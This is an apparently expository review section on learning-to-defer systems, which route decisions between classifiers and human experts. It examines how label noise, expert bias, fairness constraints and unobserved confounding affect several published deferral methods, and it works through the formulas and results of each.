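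So the two kinds of label error push in opposite directions. Random flips violate only the assumption that the labels are correct, and with a consultation cost the system defers too little. Labels copied from the expert also violate the assumption of independence, and the system defers too much. (Someone who deliberately changes labels can violate either assumption at will.)

It is easy to make a milder version of the second error by accident. Suppose three radiologists, each right 80 per cent of the time and erring independently, vote on the label. The majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time, so the labels are more accurate than any one reader. But each radiologist agrees with the majority on 84 per cent of films, because the majority includes their own vote. A model that is also right 80 per cent of the time, and errs independently of all three, agrees with the majority on only 74 per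 cent. Each radiologist therefore appears ten points better than the model, although they are equally accurate. Scoring each radiologist only against the other readers would remove this advantage.

### Closed pipelines

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study closed pipelines, which have no outside source of labels. Their example is a company that wants to automate part of its hiring. The company has no suitable training data, so the employees who will later handle difficult applications also judge the first ones, and the classifier gradually takes over.

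The deferral rule assigns weights $D_1(x),\dots,D_N(x)$ to the $N$ available decision-makers, one of which is the classifier. The weights add up to 1. For each case, the system draws a committee of $k$ members at random according to the weights, with repeats allowed, and takes the majority answer $\hat y$. It then treats $\hat y$ as the true label and updates the weights:

$$D_i(x)\;\leftarrow\;\begin{cases}D_i(x)+\delta_{\text{reward}} & \text{if member } i \text{ answered } \hat y,\\[2pt] D_i(x)-\delta_{\text{penalty}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

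With true labels, this procedure would shift weight towards accurate experts. With $\hat y$ in their place, it rewards agreement with the committee.

Keswani and colleagues show the consequence with two groups of cases, 0 and 1. A share $\alpha$ of the experts, more than half, is biased against group 0, and the rest against group 1. Every expert is always right on the group they favour and right half the time on the other. If the weights start out equal and a single expert decides each case, accuracy starts at $\alpha+0.5(1-\alpha)$ on group 1 and $(1-\alpha)+0.5\alpha$ on group 0, a difference of $\alpha-0.5$. With $\alpha=0.75$, the system starts out right on 87.5% of group 1 cases and 62.5% of group 0 cases.

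They claim that training does not shrink this gap. When one expert decides, that expert also supplies the label, so the decision always matches it. In their proof, the chosen expert's weight rises by $\delta$, and every other weight falls by $\delta/(N-1)$. For a case from group 0 with $\alpha=0.75$, the system picks an unbiased expert one time in four, which raises accuracy on that group by $0.375\,\delta N/(N-1)$. Three times in four it picks a biased one, which lowers accuracy by $0.125\,\delta N/(N-1)$. These effects cancel on average.

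The claim is about averages, and individual runs can go either way. Under this update, the expected change in an expert's weight is

$$\delta\,\frac{N D_i-1}{N-1},$$

which is zero only when the expert holds an equal share, $1/N$. An expert whom chance has lifted above that share tends to rise further, and one who has fallen below it tends to keep falling. The expert's accuracy does not appear in the formula.

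The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* also gets its labels only from deferred cases. It uses them to learn how accurate the language model is at each level of the model's own confidence. Random errors by the people who supply the labels pull the model's measured accuracy towards one half, as in the random-flip formula.

### A prior that matches experts to cases

To escape this loop, Keswani and colleagues assume a function, dSim, that uses information from outside it to score from 0 to 1 how well an expert suits a category of cases. In content moderation, the score could be high when the moderator writes in the same dialect as the post. In hiring, it could compare the employee's field with the applicant's. The scores could also come from labelling a few cases by hand and checking which experts get them right. The deferral rule starts with weights proportional to these scores instead of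 equal weights.

In the two-group example, the prior has to separate the experts sharply to make much difference to the initial gap. The prior gives score 1 to experts who are unbiased on a group and $\gamma$ to those who are biased against it. With $\alpha=0.75$, the initial gap is 0.25 at $\gamma=1$, where the prior carries no information, 0.23 at $\gamma=0.5$, and 0.10 at $\gamma=0.1$. The paper also states that the gap is always at least $\gamma/2$, which cannot be right, because at $\gamma=1$ this bound is 0.5 and the gap is only 0.25.

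Keswani and colleagues propose two algorithms. Strict-Matching first trains the deferral rule on unlabelled cases to reproduce the prior's weights, then applies the ordinary updates. Smooth-Matching combines the prior with the learned rule and gradually reduces the prior's weight. After $t$ cases, the prior has weight $T/(t+T)$ and the learned rule has the rest, so with $T=500$ the two count equally after 500 cases.

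Two theorems support the approach, but both are weaker than they look. The first applies when the prior gives the most accurate expert for a group at least $\beta$ more weight than any other expert. Keswani and colleagues conclude that this expert's weight rises by at least $2\beta\delta$ per step in expectation, but their proof counts $\beta$ twice, and the correct figure is $\beta\delta$. The larger problem is that the proof never uses the expert's accuracy, so if the prior favoured a less accurate expert, that expert's weight would rise in the same way.

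The second theorem concerns an expert who is always right but starts with a low weight $w$. If accurate experts together hold more than half the weight for that group, the committee's majority is usually right, and an accurate newcomer should gain by agreeing with it. According to the theorem, the newcomer's expected weight rises when

$$w\;>\;1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{2N}\Big)^{1/k}.$$

For 40 experts, a classifier and committees of five, the threshold is 0.0125, about half an equal share. This threshold is too low at least when $k=1$, where it equals $1/(2N)$ but the expected change calculated above is positive only when $w$ exceeds $1/N$. An expert with no prior weight does not meet even the theorem's condition.

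Both theorems describe the expected direction of a single step. Neither shows how accurate the finished system will be.

### Two tests with simulated experts

The first test uses 2,000 artificial points, half orange and half blue. A classifier can separate the two classes of orange points by position, but the blue points have random labels, so no classifier can exceed an overall accuracy of 0.75. One simulated expert is always right on orange points and right 20 per cent of the time on blue ones. The other has these accuracies reversed. The experts can use the colour, while the classifier and the deferral rule can use only the position.

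With a weak prior, which gave the right expert for each colour a score of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, one run of Strict-Matching reached an accuracy of 0.92. Its accuracy was 0.99 on the blue points, most of which went to the second expert, and 0.85 on the orange points, about 80 per cent of which the classifier decided. When the prior gave both experts the same score, accuracy was 0.60, the same as choosing between them at random. Smooth-Matching's accuracy never exceeded about 0.75. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates, since mixing in the prior reduces the learned rule's influence on each decision.

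The second test is content moderation, with 25,000 Twitter posts labelled as offensive or not, some in African-American English and the rest in standard English. Of 40 simulated experts, 30 know mainly standard English and 10 know mainly African-American English. Each expert's accuracy is between just over 0.6 and 1 on the dialect they mainly know, and 0.3 lower on the other.

The group results in the paper contradict this design. A randomly chosen expert is right on 73.5 per cent of standard English posts and 58.5 per cent of African-American English posts, so the majority of a random committee of five should score about 0.88 on standard English and 0.66 on African-American English. The paper reports 0.66 for standard English and 0.87 for African-American English, and its appendix does not explain the reversal. The paper has most likely swapped the names of the groups. The random committee's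 overall score of 0.79 supports this explanation, because it fits a collection in which 64 per cent of posts are in the dialect that most experts know, but the paper gives 64 per cent as the share of African-American English. The table therefore identifies the groups by what the experts know.

| Method | All posts | Dialect that most experts know | Dialect that few experts know |
|---|---|---|---|
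| Random committee of five | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Strict-Matching | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Smooth-Matching | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

In these runs, the prior named two suitable experts for each dialect and gave the other 36 no weight. Both algorithms beat the random committee, mainly on the dialect that few experts know. The gain over training with no prior, which scored about 0.70 on that dialect, was only two points, and the standard deviation over 20 repetitions was five points, so the evidence that two named experts are enough is weak. When the prior named more experts, up to ten per dialect, Strict-Matching narrowed the gap between the groups further. Smooth-Matching still left a gap, and its results varied widely. This may be partly because it used $T=10{,}000$, which would leave the prior with a third of the weight even after all 20,000 training posts.

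Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real experts to test. Public datasets usually give only combined labels or lack the information about annotators' backgrounds needed to build a prior.

### Consensus labels from several annotators

When several people have labelled each case, their disagreements can help identify which labels are wrong. Research on learning with noisy labels uses these disagreements to train better classifiers, but the classifiers then make decisions without human help. *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combines such training with human help at decision time. Its method, LECOMH, needs no clean labels.

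LECOMH works in three stages. It first trains a classifier on one randomly chosen annotation per image, using techniques designed for noisy labels. Many of these techniques assume that examples the network fits easily are more likely to have correct labels. Next, an existing tool, CROWDLAB, combines all the annotations of an image with the classifier's prediction to produce a consensus label and a quality score, and LECOMH discards images that score 0.5 or less. Finally, LECOMH trains two more networks on the consensus labels, with a penalty for each person consulted. One network decides how many people to ask, from none to all, and the other combines their answers with the classifier's prediction. LECOMH is therefore not a pure deferral system, in which the consulted person's answer would be final.

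The table gives accuracy in per cent. The softmax surrogate and LECOMH results are at 50 per cent coverage. The two middle columns use simulated annotators who mislabel about 20 or 50 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, and the last column uses colon tissue images that three pathologists labelled.

| Method | CIFAR-10, human annotators | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 50% noise | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
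| Classifier alone | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.9 | 82.4 |
| One annotator | 95.1 | 79.4 | 49.3 | 92.5 |
| Softmax surrogate | 96.4 | 89.3 | 74.3 | 92.4 |
| Majority of three annotators | 97.5 | 92.5 | 62.6 | 99.6 |
| LECOMH | 98.8 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 99.6 |

The classifier row shows that noise-resistant training produced a classifier that was right on 95.9 per cent of test images, even with annotators who were wrong half the time. The softmax surrogate's 74.3 per cent in the same column is weak evidence about the effect of bad training labels, because its classifier began with the same kind of noise-resistant training. Half of the images had to go to an annotator who was right half the time, which pulls the accuracy of any pure deferral system towards the midpoint of 95.9 and 49.3 per cent. LECOMH avoids this because its combining network can overrule the annotator, but it gains almost nothing over the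 classifier alone. The 20 per cent column is better evidence for collaboration, because adding people who were much less accurate than the classifier raised accuracy by two points.

The colon tissue column needs more caution because its reference labels are majority votes of the same annotators the system consults. The majority vote of three annotators therefore scores 99.6 per cent almost by definition, and LECOMH matches it. This is the same problem as in the example of three voting radiologists, but here it is in the test data. It also affects the paper's chest X-ray tests, where LECOMH beat the majority vote by half a percentage point or less.

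LECOMH picks at random whom to consult. *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* introduces its successor, LECODU, which adds the option of leaving the decision entirely to people. LECODU outperformed both people alone and the model alone, even with very unreliable annotators. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents CL2DC, which chooses a specific expert and then either defers to that expert or combines the expert's answer with the classifier's. Averaged over all levels of coverage, CL2DC scored 88.9 per cent on CIFAR-100 with three simulated specialists, compared with 81.2 for LECODU. On chest X-rays with three human readers, CL2DC scored 91.5 and LECODU 88.2.

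CL2DC also trains on CROWDLAB's consensus labels, and without a further constraint it would almost never let the classifier decide alone. Its developers attribute this to experts' generally higher accuracy. The labels probably contribute, since each expert's answer helps determine the consensus. CL2DC therefore adds a penalty that grows during training while the classifier handles less than a target share of cases. The penalty controls how many cases go to experts, but it does not correct the choice of cases if the labels make experts appear more accurate than they are.

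*L2CU* (2026) preserves each annotator's pattern of answers instead of averaging out disagreements between annotators. It trains models for different annotator profiles so that the system can adapt to people who were not in the training data.

The evidence for all these methods is experimental. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that consistency analyses generally take the labels and the experts' costs as given. The guarantee derived above for random flips holds only when there are two possible answers, errors are independent and consultation is free. A consensus label that includes the expert's own vote does not meet the independence condition.

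### Learning from a few demonstrations

Expert answers can also be missing rather than wrong. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes one solution, Probabilistic L2D (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which uses expectation-maximisation to alternate between estimating the missing answers and refitting the model to them. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* instead limits how often experts are queried during training.

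*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) presents a method for learning a new expert's strengths from a few dozen answers. The method assumes that every training image has a correct reference label and that only the experts' answers are scarce. One network takes a small set of images, with their true labels and the expert's answers, and summarises the expert's behaviour. A second network uses this summary to predict whether the expert would be right on any other image. During training, the second network also learns from its own predictions on images the expert never saw, when its confidence is at least 0.95. The system then generates an answer for every remaining image, using the true label where it predicts that the expert would be right and a random wrong label elsewhere. The deferral rule trains on these generated answers.

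The method needed few examples when tested with ten simulated experts. Each expert was always right on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and always wrong on the other two. With 100 answers per expert, the best variant reached 89.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.3 per cent for the deliberately weak classifier alone. On a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, 86 answers per expert raised accuracy from 74.8 to 92.9 per cent.

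Ramgolam and colleagues say that this efficiency comes with sensitivity to label noise. The method needs a clean starting set in which each expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on a given type of image. They contrast it with Probabilistic L2D, which uses more data to cope with noisy annotations. They did not measure the effect of label noise, and their simulated experts are perfectly consistent by design.

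Simple arithmetic supports the warning. In the smallest setting, the system sees two expert answers per class. If one record in ten is wrong, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the two is wrong, leaving the system with conflicting or false evidence about the class. With ten answers per class, the chance that half or more are wrong is below 0.2 per cent. A mistake in the small set also spreads, because the system uses that set to generate the expert's answers for all the other images in the class.

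## Experts whose errors are systematic

Random errors partly cancel when several people judge the same case, but systematic errors do not. If five radiologists each read a film correctly 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. But if one kind of faint shadow misleads most radiologists, so that each reads such films correctly only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time, and a larger panel does worse.

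A deferral system can work around an expert's systematic bias if its deferral rule can identify the cases it affects. Suppose an expert is right on 95 per cent of younger patients and 65 per cent of older ones, and a model is right on 80 per cent of both. If the two groups are the same size, the expert and the model each score 80 per cent overall. A rule that uses the patient's age can send younger patients to the expert and keep older ones with the model, which raises the score to 87.5 per cent. A rule without access to age, or to anything correlated with it, does no better than the model alone.

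The better rule also creates a 15-point gap between the age groups, where the model alone had none. Neither group is worse off than with the model, but an organisation that has to treat the groups alike may still reject the rule. Maximising accuracy does not prevent such gaps, so researchers have added fairness terms to the deferral objective.

### A penalty for unequal errors

Madras and colleagues tested such a term on two datasets. COMPAS supplied about 11,000 cases from criminal defendants' records. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the protected attribute is race (black or non-black). Heritage Health supplied about 67,000 cases from insurance records. The task is to predict whether a patient's Charlson Index, a measure of serious illness, is above zero, and the protected attribute is age (over or under 70).

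The experts were neural networks that received one fact the model lacked. On COMPAS this was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which reveals the outcome for violent reoffenders and adds little for anyone else. On Heritage Health it was the patient's main diagnosis group. With this information, an expert trained only for accuracy had an error rate of 24 per cent on COMPAS and 16 per cent on Heritage Health, compared with 29 and 21 per cent for the baseline model.

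Madras and colleagues also built a highly biased expert by rewarding the network for treating the groups unequally. They made an inconsistent expert by flipping 30 per cent of the answers about defendants below the average age, or about male patients. Flipping that many answers lowers an accuracy of 76 per cent to about 60 per cent. The inconsistent expert was less accurate overall than the model.

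Their training objective has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-s)\,\ell(y,\hat y_M)+s\,\ell(y,\hat y_D)+\gamma s\big]\;+\;\alpha_{\text{fair}}\,\tfrac12\,(D_0+D_1).$$

Here $s$ is 1 when the case goes to the expert, $\hat y_M$ and $\hat y_D$ are the model's and the expert's predictions, $\ell$ is the loss on a prediction, and $\gamma$ is a charge for deferring. $D_0$ is the difference between the groups' false positive rates and $D_1$ the difference between their false negative rates:

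$$D_i=\big|\,P(\hat y\neq i\mid y=i,A=0)-P(\hat y\neq i\mid y=i,A=1)\,\big|.$$

$A$ is the protected attribute and $\hat y$ is the system's final answer, whether it came from the model or the expert. The penalty therefore covers both the model's and the expert's errors, and training can reduce the penalty by changing who decides. Raising $\alpha_{\text{fair}}$ puts more weight on equality relative to accuracy. The biased expert was trained with the same kind of penalty, using $\alpha_{\text{fair}}=-0.1$.

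The comparison was with abstention under the same fairness penalty. When the abstaining system declined a case, the same expert decided it.

With the accurate expert, deferral gave a better trade-off between accuracy and disparity than abstention did. The advantage was largest among systems that deferred most of their cases. Because the expert was already accurate, Madras and colleagues conclude that deferral helped mainly by making outcomes fairer.

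Deferral kept its advantage with the highly biased expert. Across more than 1,000 training settings on COMPAS, systems trained with this expert were more likely than those trained with the accurate one to defer fewer than 20 per cent of cases. They also deferred at different rates for the two racial groups, which can offset an expert's bias. The abstaining systems could not adapt in this way.

With the inconsistent expert, deferral was more accurate than abstention at every deferral rate, and the best deferral systems beat both the model and the expert. Roughly the first 40 per cent of deferred cases raised accuracy. The rule deferred more cases from the group on which the expert was reliable and fewer from the group on which the expert was unreliable. When cases were split into four subgroups by the protected attribute and the expert's reliability, accuracy on the worst-served subgroup rose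 along with overall accuracy.

This last result required a deferral rule that took the whole case as input. Madras and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which defers whenever the model's score falls between two thresholds. Because this rule relies only on the model's score, it could not adapt to the inconsistent expert.

As in Mozannar and Sontag's tests, the experts did not change after training. Madras and colleagues suggest that developers could pool answers from many decision-makers instead of recording those of one in particular. Pooling captures the biases that people share, but opposite biases cancel out, so two prejudiced experts can look like a single fair one.

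### Several experts with different biases

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, model each expert separately. For every case, their deferral rule gives each expert and the classifier a weight between 0 and 1. In a yes-or-no task, the system answers "yes" if the combined weight of the experts and classifier that answered "yes" exceeds one half. Training updates the classifier and the weights together.

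Let $L_z$ be the average training loss on group $z$. Keswani and colleagues propose two fair versions of the objective:

$$\min\;\sum_z L_z\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min\;\max_z L_z.$$

One objective is the sum of the group losses, which counts every group equally, however small. The other, called minimax, minimises the loss of the worst-off group. With two groups, the minimax solution provably never has a wider gap between group losses than the solution that ignores groups. But the better-off group's loss cannot fall, because the worse-off group's loss does not rise and the solution that ignores groups already has the lowest average loss.

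They tested the method on the offensive and inoffensive Twitter posts that they later used in their study of closed pipelines, and put the share in African-American English at 36 per cent. Fifteen of the 20 simulated experts were less accurate on posts in African-American English, and the other five were less accurate on the remaining posts. Each expert's accuracy on the group it judged more accurately was a random number between 0.6 and 1, and its accuracy on the other group lay between 0.6 and that number. The table gives average accuracy over 100 repetitions.

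| Method | All posts | African-American English | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Random committee of five | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Random committee of experts suited to the dialect | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Most reliable experts overall | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Learned weights, no fairness term | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Learned weights, groups count equally | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
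| Learned weights, minimax | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Minimax, five members drawn by weight | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Minimax training did best, beating learned weights without a fairness term by six points, but the fairness objective alone probably does not explain the gain. The version without the term minimises the overall loss directly, so if its training had reached the optimum, minimax could not have achieved a lower overall loss. The gain more likely comes from incomplete training or from the mismatch between the smooth loss and accuracy.

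The figures for the separate dialects also need caution. Keswani and colleagues elsewhere report that the same classifier was 84 per cent accurate on African-American English and 91 per cent accurate on other posts, which contradicts the table. Most experts were biased against African-American English, so the random committee should have done worse on it, but the committee did slightly better.

The experiment also shows little saving in labour. The classifier received about 5 per cent of the weight on average, so a committee of five almost always included several human experts. Choosing the most reliable experts scored 0.96, better than two of the three learned versions, but it sends all the work to a few people.

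Keswani and colleagues then paid 170 crowdworkers to label 1,471 posts, with about ten answers per post. Individual accuracy ranged from 38 to 98 per cent and averaged 77. The classifier alone scored 78 per cent and the learned weights scored 85, so human answers helped. But the minimax version also scored 85 per cent, with the same group accuracies as the version without a fairness term. The version that counts groups equally scored 84. A plain majority vote of everyone who had labelled a post scored 87 per cent.

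One reason may be that the workers had little dialect bias to correct. Ninety-two of them were more accurate on posts outside African-American English, by 8.5 points on average, and 75 were more accurate on African-American English, by 7.1 points. Most workers labelled only 25 to 50 posts in each dialect, so even an unbiased worker would show a gap of about six to nine points by chance. Scarce data also made it hard to identify good workers. When the system consulted only some of the workers, it needed a committee of about 60 to match the classifier.

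### Fairness limits imposed after training

A penalty discourages disparity but does not cap it, so a developer who needs a gap of at most five points has to train with many penalty weights to find ones that meet that limit. In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) set the limit directly and adjust the decision rules after training.

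A fair model and a fair expert can form an unfair system. In one example, there are four equally common cases, and the correct answer is "yes" in all of them.

| Case | Group | Model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 3 | 1 | right | right |
| 4 | 1 | wrong | wrong |

The model and the expert are each right on half of each group. The most accurate deferral rule leaves case 1 to the model and defers case 2 to the expert, so the system is always right on group 0 but right on only half of group 1. No rule can improve group 1, because the model and the expert fail on the same case. The system can be equally accurate on both groups only if it gives up its gain on group 0. Checking the model and the expert separately would not have revealed this disparity.

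The framework applies to several kinds of limit. The simplest is demographic parity, which requires the groups to receive positive answers at similar rates. The solution puts a charge $t_A$ on each positive answer. If group 1 receives too many, its charge is $k/P(A=1)$, and group 0 gets a subsidy, $-k/P(A=0)$. Write $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_0(x)$ for the probabilities that "yes" and "no" are correct, $a(x)$ for the expert's accuracy, and $b(x)$ for the probability that the expert answers "yes". The system defers when

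$$a(x)-t_A\,b(x)\;>\;\max\{\eta_0(x),\;\eta_1(x)-t_A\}.$$

When the model keeps the case, it gives the answer with the larger score on the right-hand side. With $k=0$, this is the ordinary optimal rule.

Suppose "no" is correct for 70 per cent of cases of one kind, and the model answers "no" to all of them, scoring 0.70. A lenient expert is right on 75 per cent of them but answers "yes" 55 per cent of the time. Without a fairness limit, the system defers to the expert. If the groups are equally large and $k=0.05$, the limit subtracts 0.10 from the score for each "yes" in group 1 and adds 0.10 for each "yes" in group 0. The expert's average score in group 1 drops to 0.695, below the model's 0.70, so the system stops deferring there. In group 0 it rises to 0.805, and those cases still go to the expert.

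A developer estimates these probabilities from training records and tunes $k$ on separate validation records until the estimated gap is within the tolerance $\delta$. With only one limit, finding $k$ is simple because the gap changes in one direction as $k$ grows. The rule may have to decide some borderline cases at random. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best rule without randomness can be intractable (NP-hard), even when the only limit is on how many cases the expert can take.

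A limit of this kind can fail if the system has misjudged the expert's bias, because during tuning the method calculates the gap from its estimate of $b(x)$, not from the answers the expert will give. If the estimate for deferred cases in one group is off by $e$ on average, the true gap can differ from the calculated one by $e$ times the share of that group's cases that the system defers. Suppose the system defers 40 per cent of group 1 and expects the expert to approve half of those cases, but the expert approves only 35 per cent. This adds an error of six points, so a system tuned to a gap of five points could have a true gap of eleven.

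Charusaie and Samadi prove that the true gap exceeds the tolerance $\delta$ by at most the error in the estimated scores plus a sampling term that shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of validation records. A developer can compensate by tightening $\delta$ by the same total, but only if the size of the estimation error is known. More records reduce the sampling term, but they do not help if the records describe the expert wrongly. If the possible error is larger than $\delta$, the developer cannot tighten $\delta$ enough to compensate.

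In tests on COMPAS with real human predictions for 1,000 defendants, the method reached lower disparity than the penalty of Madras and colleagues, but it was not necessarily more accurate when disparity did not matter. On census data about income, with a simulated expert who was right for 85 per cent of white people and 60 per cent of others, the system kept to its limits on new cases. The expert's bias was the same in those cases as in the training data, so this test does not cover situations where the system misjudges the expert.

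### Missing answers and limited capacity

Leitão and colleagues' objection about missing human answers is stronger when there are several experts, because learning each expert's biases ideally requires every expert's answer on every training case. In their main example, fraud analysts review only about 5 per cent of online purchases, those a model is least confident about. If ten analysts all reviewed every deferred purchase, the team could handle only a tenth as many as it could with one analyst per purchase.

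Leitão and colleagues point out that training a model to fill in the missing answers breaks down when the reviewed cases are not a random sample. For example, an analyst's accuracy on the hardest purchases may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the easy ones. Keswani and colleagues did train on incomplete answers, but their posts had not been assigned to workers based on a model's confidence.

They also object that these methods choose the best expert for each case separately and ignore capacity. If one analyst is better than the rest at everything, that analyst is assigned every deferred purchase. A sensible manager would reserve that analyst for the cases the others are most likely to get wrong, which requires planning assignments for the whole batch at once.

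Later work addresses part of this problem. The expectation-maximisation and budgeted-query methods described in the previous section reduce the number of expert answers needed for training. Charusaie and Samadi's framework can cap the average share of cases sent to the expert while also applying a fairness limit. But this cap does not stop one analyst from receiving more cases in a day than anyone could review.

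Leitão and colleagues also note that a decision can make it impossible to observe the outcome needed to judge it. Nobody finds out whether a declined purchase was fraudulent, or whether a defendant who was denied bail would have reoffended. An expert's apparent error rate therefore depends partly on which decisions the expert made.

### When apparent bias is knowledge

Suppose a doctor gives a drug more often to one group of patients than to another group with the same recorded symptoms. A demographic-parity limit counts the whole difference as unfair, but the doctor may have noticed something at the bedside that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome (an unobserved confounder). This can make a deferral rule trained on past outcomes overrate the algorithm and take cases away from a doctor who was deciding well.

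*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives an example in which all patients look identical in the records, but half have a hidden trait. Outcomes are risk scores, so lower is better.

| Patient | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| With the hidden trait | −2 | 0 |
| Without it | 0 | −1 |

The doctor can partly detect the trait, and treats 80 per cent of patients who have it and 20 per cent of those who do not. The doctor's average outcome is −1.2, compared with −1.0 for treating everyone and −0.5 for treating no one, so an algorithm that cannot detect the trait should leave these patients to the doctor.

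Four in five treated patients have the trait, so the average recorded outcome among treated patients is −1.6. An algorithm that takes this figure at face value would rate treating everyone above following the doctor's decisions. The doctor also appears to be guessing, because exactly half of a set of patients who look identical in the records were treated.

That impression could be correct in a different hospital. Suppose the doctor there tosses a coin to decide whom to treat. If treated, 80 per cent of all patients would score −2 and the rest would score 0. If untreated, 80 per cent would score −1 and the rest would score 0, independently of how they would score if treated. The records would have the same statistics as before, but treating everyone would actually give −1.6, and the algorithm should take over. No amount of data of this kind can distinguish the skilled doctor from the one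 tossing a coin, so the developer has to assume something about how much the doctor might know.

### Bounding the influence of unrecorded facts

The marginal sensitivity model turns that assumption into a number, $\Gamma\geq1$. Let $\tilde e$ be the probability of the decision the doctor made, given only the recorded facts, and $e$ the probability given the hidden facts as well. The model assumes that

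$$\frac1\Gamma\;\leq\;\frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)}\;\leq\;\Gamma.$$

Hidden facts can therefore multiply or divide the odds of a decision by at most $\Gamma$. With $\Gamma=1$ they have no influence. In the example, $\tilde e$ is 0.5 (odds of 1) and the hidden trait moves $e$ to 0.8 or 0.2 (odds of 4 or 1/4), so the true value of $\Gamma$ is 4.

The bound matters because estimating an algorithm's results from someone else's decisions requires weights. If the doctor treated only a fifth of a certain kind of patient, each one treated must count as five. The correct weight is $W=1/e$, but only $\tilde W=1/\tilde e$ can be estimated from the records. Under the sensitivity model, the correct weight lies between $1+(\tilde W-1)/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma(\tilde W-1)$. For $\tilde W=2$ and $\Gamma=4$, the range is 1.25 to 5.

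Gao and Yin choose the algorithm and the deferral rule that do best under the least favourable weights in this range. Let $\phi(x)$ be the probability of sending a case to the human, $\pi(t\mid x)$ the probability that the algorithm chooses treatment $t$, $C(x)$ the cost of consulting the human, and $\pi_c$ a baseline policy that the system should beat, such as never treating. For $n$ past cases with decisions $t_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the objective is

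$$\min_{\pi,\phi}\,\max_{W}\;\frac1n\sum_i\phi(x_i)\big(y_i+C(x_i)\big)+\sum_t\frac{\sum_{i:\,t_i=t}\big[(1-\phi(x_i))\pi(t\mid x_i)-\pi_c(t\mid x_i)\big]W_i\,y_i}{\sum_{i:\,t_i=t}W_i}.$$

The left-hand sum contains no weights because the outcomes of the human's past decisions are on record. Their average measures the human's performance, including the effect of whatever the human knew. Only the results of the algorithm and the baseline are uncertain and need weights. The objective compares the system's risk with the baseline's, and a negative value means the system improves on the baseline.

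Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the worst weights, which is easy because each is at one end of its allowed range. The method sorts the cases by how much they add to the risk, gives the highest allowed weights to those above a cutoff and the lowest to the rest, and searches for the worst cutoff. The second step keeps those weights fixed and improves the algorithm and the deferral rule by gradient descent.

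In the example with $\Gamma=4$, the worst-case weights are 1.25 for treated patients who scored −2 and 5 for those who scored 0. Four in five treated patients have the smaller weight, so the weighted average is −1.0, which is the true result of treating everyone. The doctor achieves −1.2, so the patients stay with the doctor.

Gao and Yin prove that, with high probability, the system's true risk relative to the baseline is at most the minimised worst-case value plus a margin. For suitably simple policies and deferral rules, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of records. It grows when some treatments were very unlikely for some patients. If the worst-case value is negative by more than the margin, the system beats the baseline. A similar result covers improvement over the human working alone, so a developer can check both. The guarantee requires $\Gamma$ to be at least as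 large as the hidden facts' true influence. It also assumes that past human outcomes predict future ones, which fails if the human changes.

### Setting the bound too low or too high

In the example, the worst-case result of treating everyone is $-8/(4+\Gamma)$. This is −1.6 at $\Gamma=1$, −1.33 at $\Gamma=2$ and −1.0 at $\Gamma=4$, and it crosses the doctor's −1.2 at about $\Gamma=2.7$. The system treats everyone below that value and defers above it.

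If the doctor can detect the trait, setting $\Gamma$ to 2 makes the average outcome worse by 0.2, and the guarantee no longer holds. Setting $\Gamma$ to 4 leaves patients with the doctor even if the doctor is tossing a coin, which forgoes an improvement of 0.4. A high $\Gamma$ therefore protects skilled experts, but it can also protect biased or careless ones, because choosing a high value means assuming that decisions the records cannot explain may have had good reasons.

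Gao and Yin's synthetic experiment used a human whose hidden information multiplied or divided the odds of treatment by about 12. When they set $\Gamma$ far below this, their method did about as well as methods that ignore confounding. With $\Gamma$ near the true value, the method clearly improved on never treating and beat the human. An equally cautious algorithm that could not defer to a human almost never matched the human at any setting. In a further test with three simulated humans who had different amounts of hidden information, a version that chose among them did better still.

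They also ran semi-synthetic tests on 10,459 credit applications and about 7,300 patients from a stroke trial. Two of the three simulated decision-makers had almost no hidden information, and the third had hidden information that shifted the odds by a factor of up to 2.7. The method did best with $\Gamma$ set correctly for each decision-maker. Using the highest value for all three reduced the gain but still beat never treating. Methods that ignored confounding also beat never treating for the credit applications, but not consistently for the stroke patients.

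These simulations favour deferral, because the simulated human could always tell from the hidden information which option was better. None included a human who used that information in a prejudiced way. A test with five real annotators, who judged whether sentences were scientific, also gave good results over a wide range of $\Gamma$. But Gao and Yin created the confounding themselves, by deleting a fifth of the records in each treatment group based on their outcomes.

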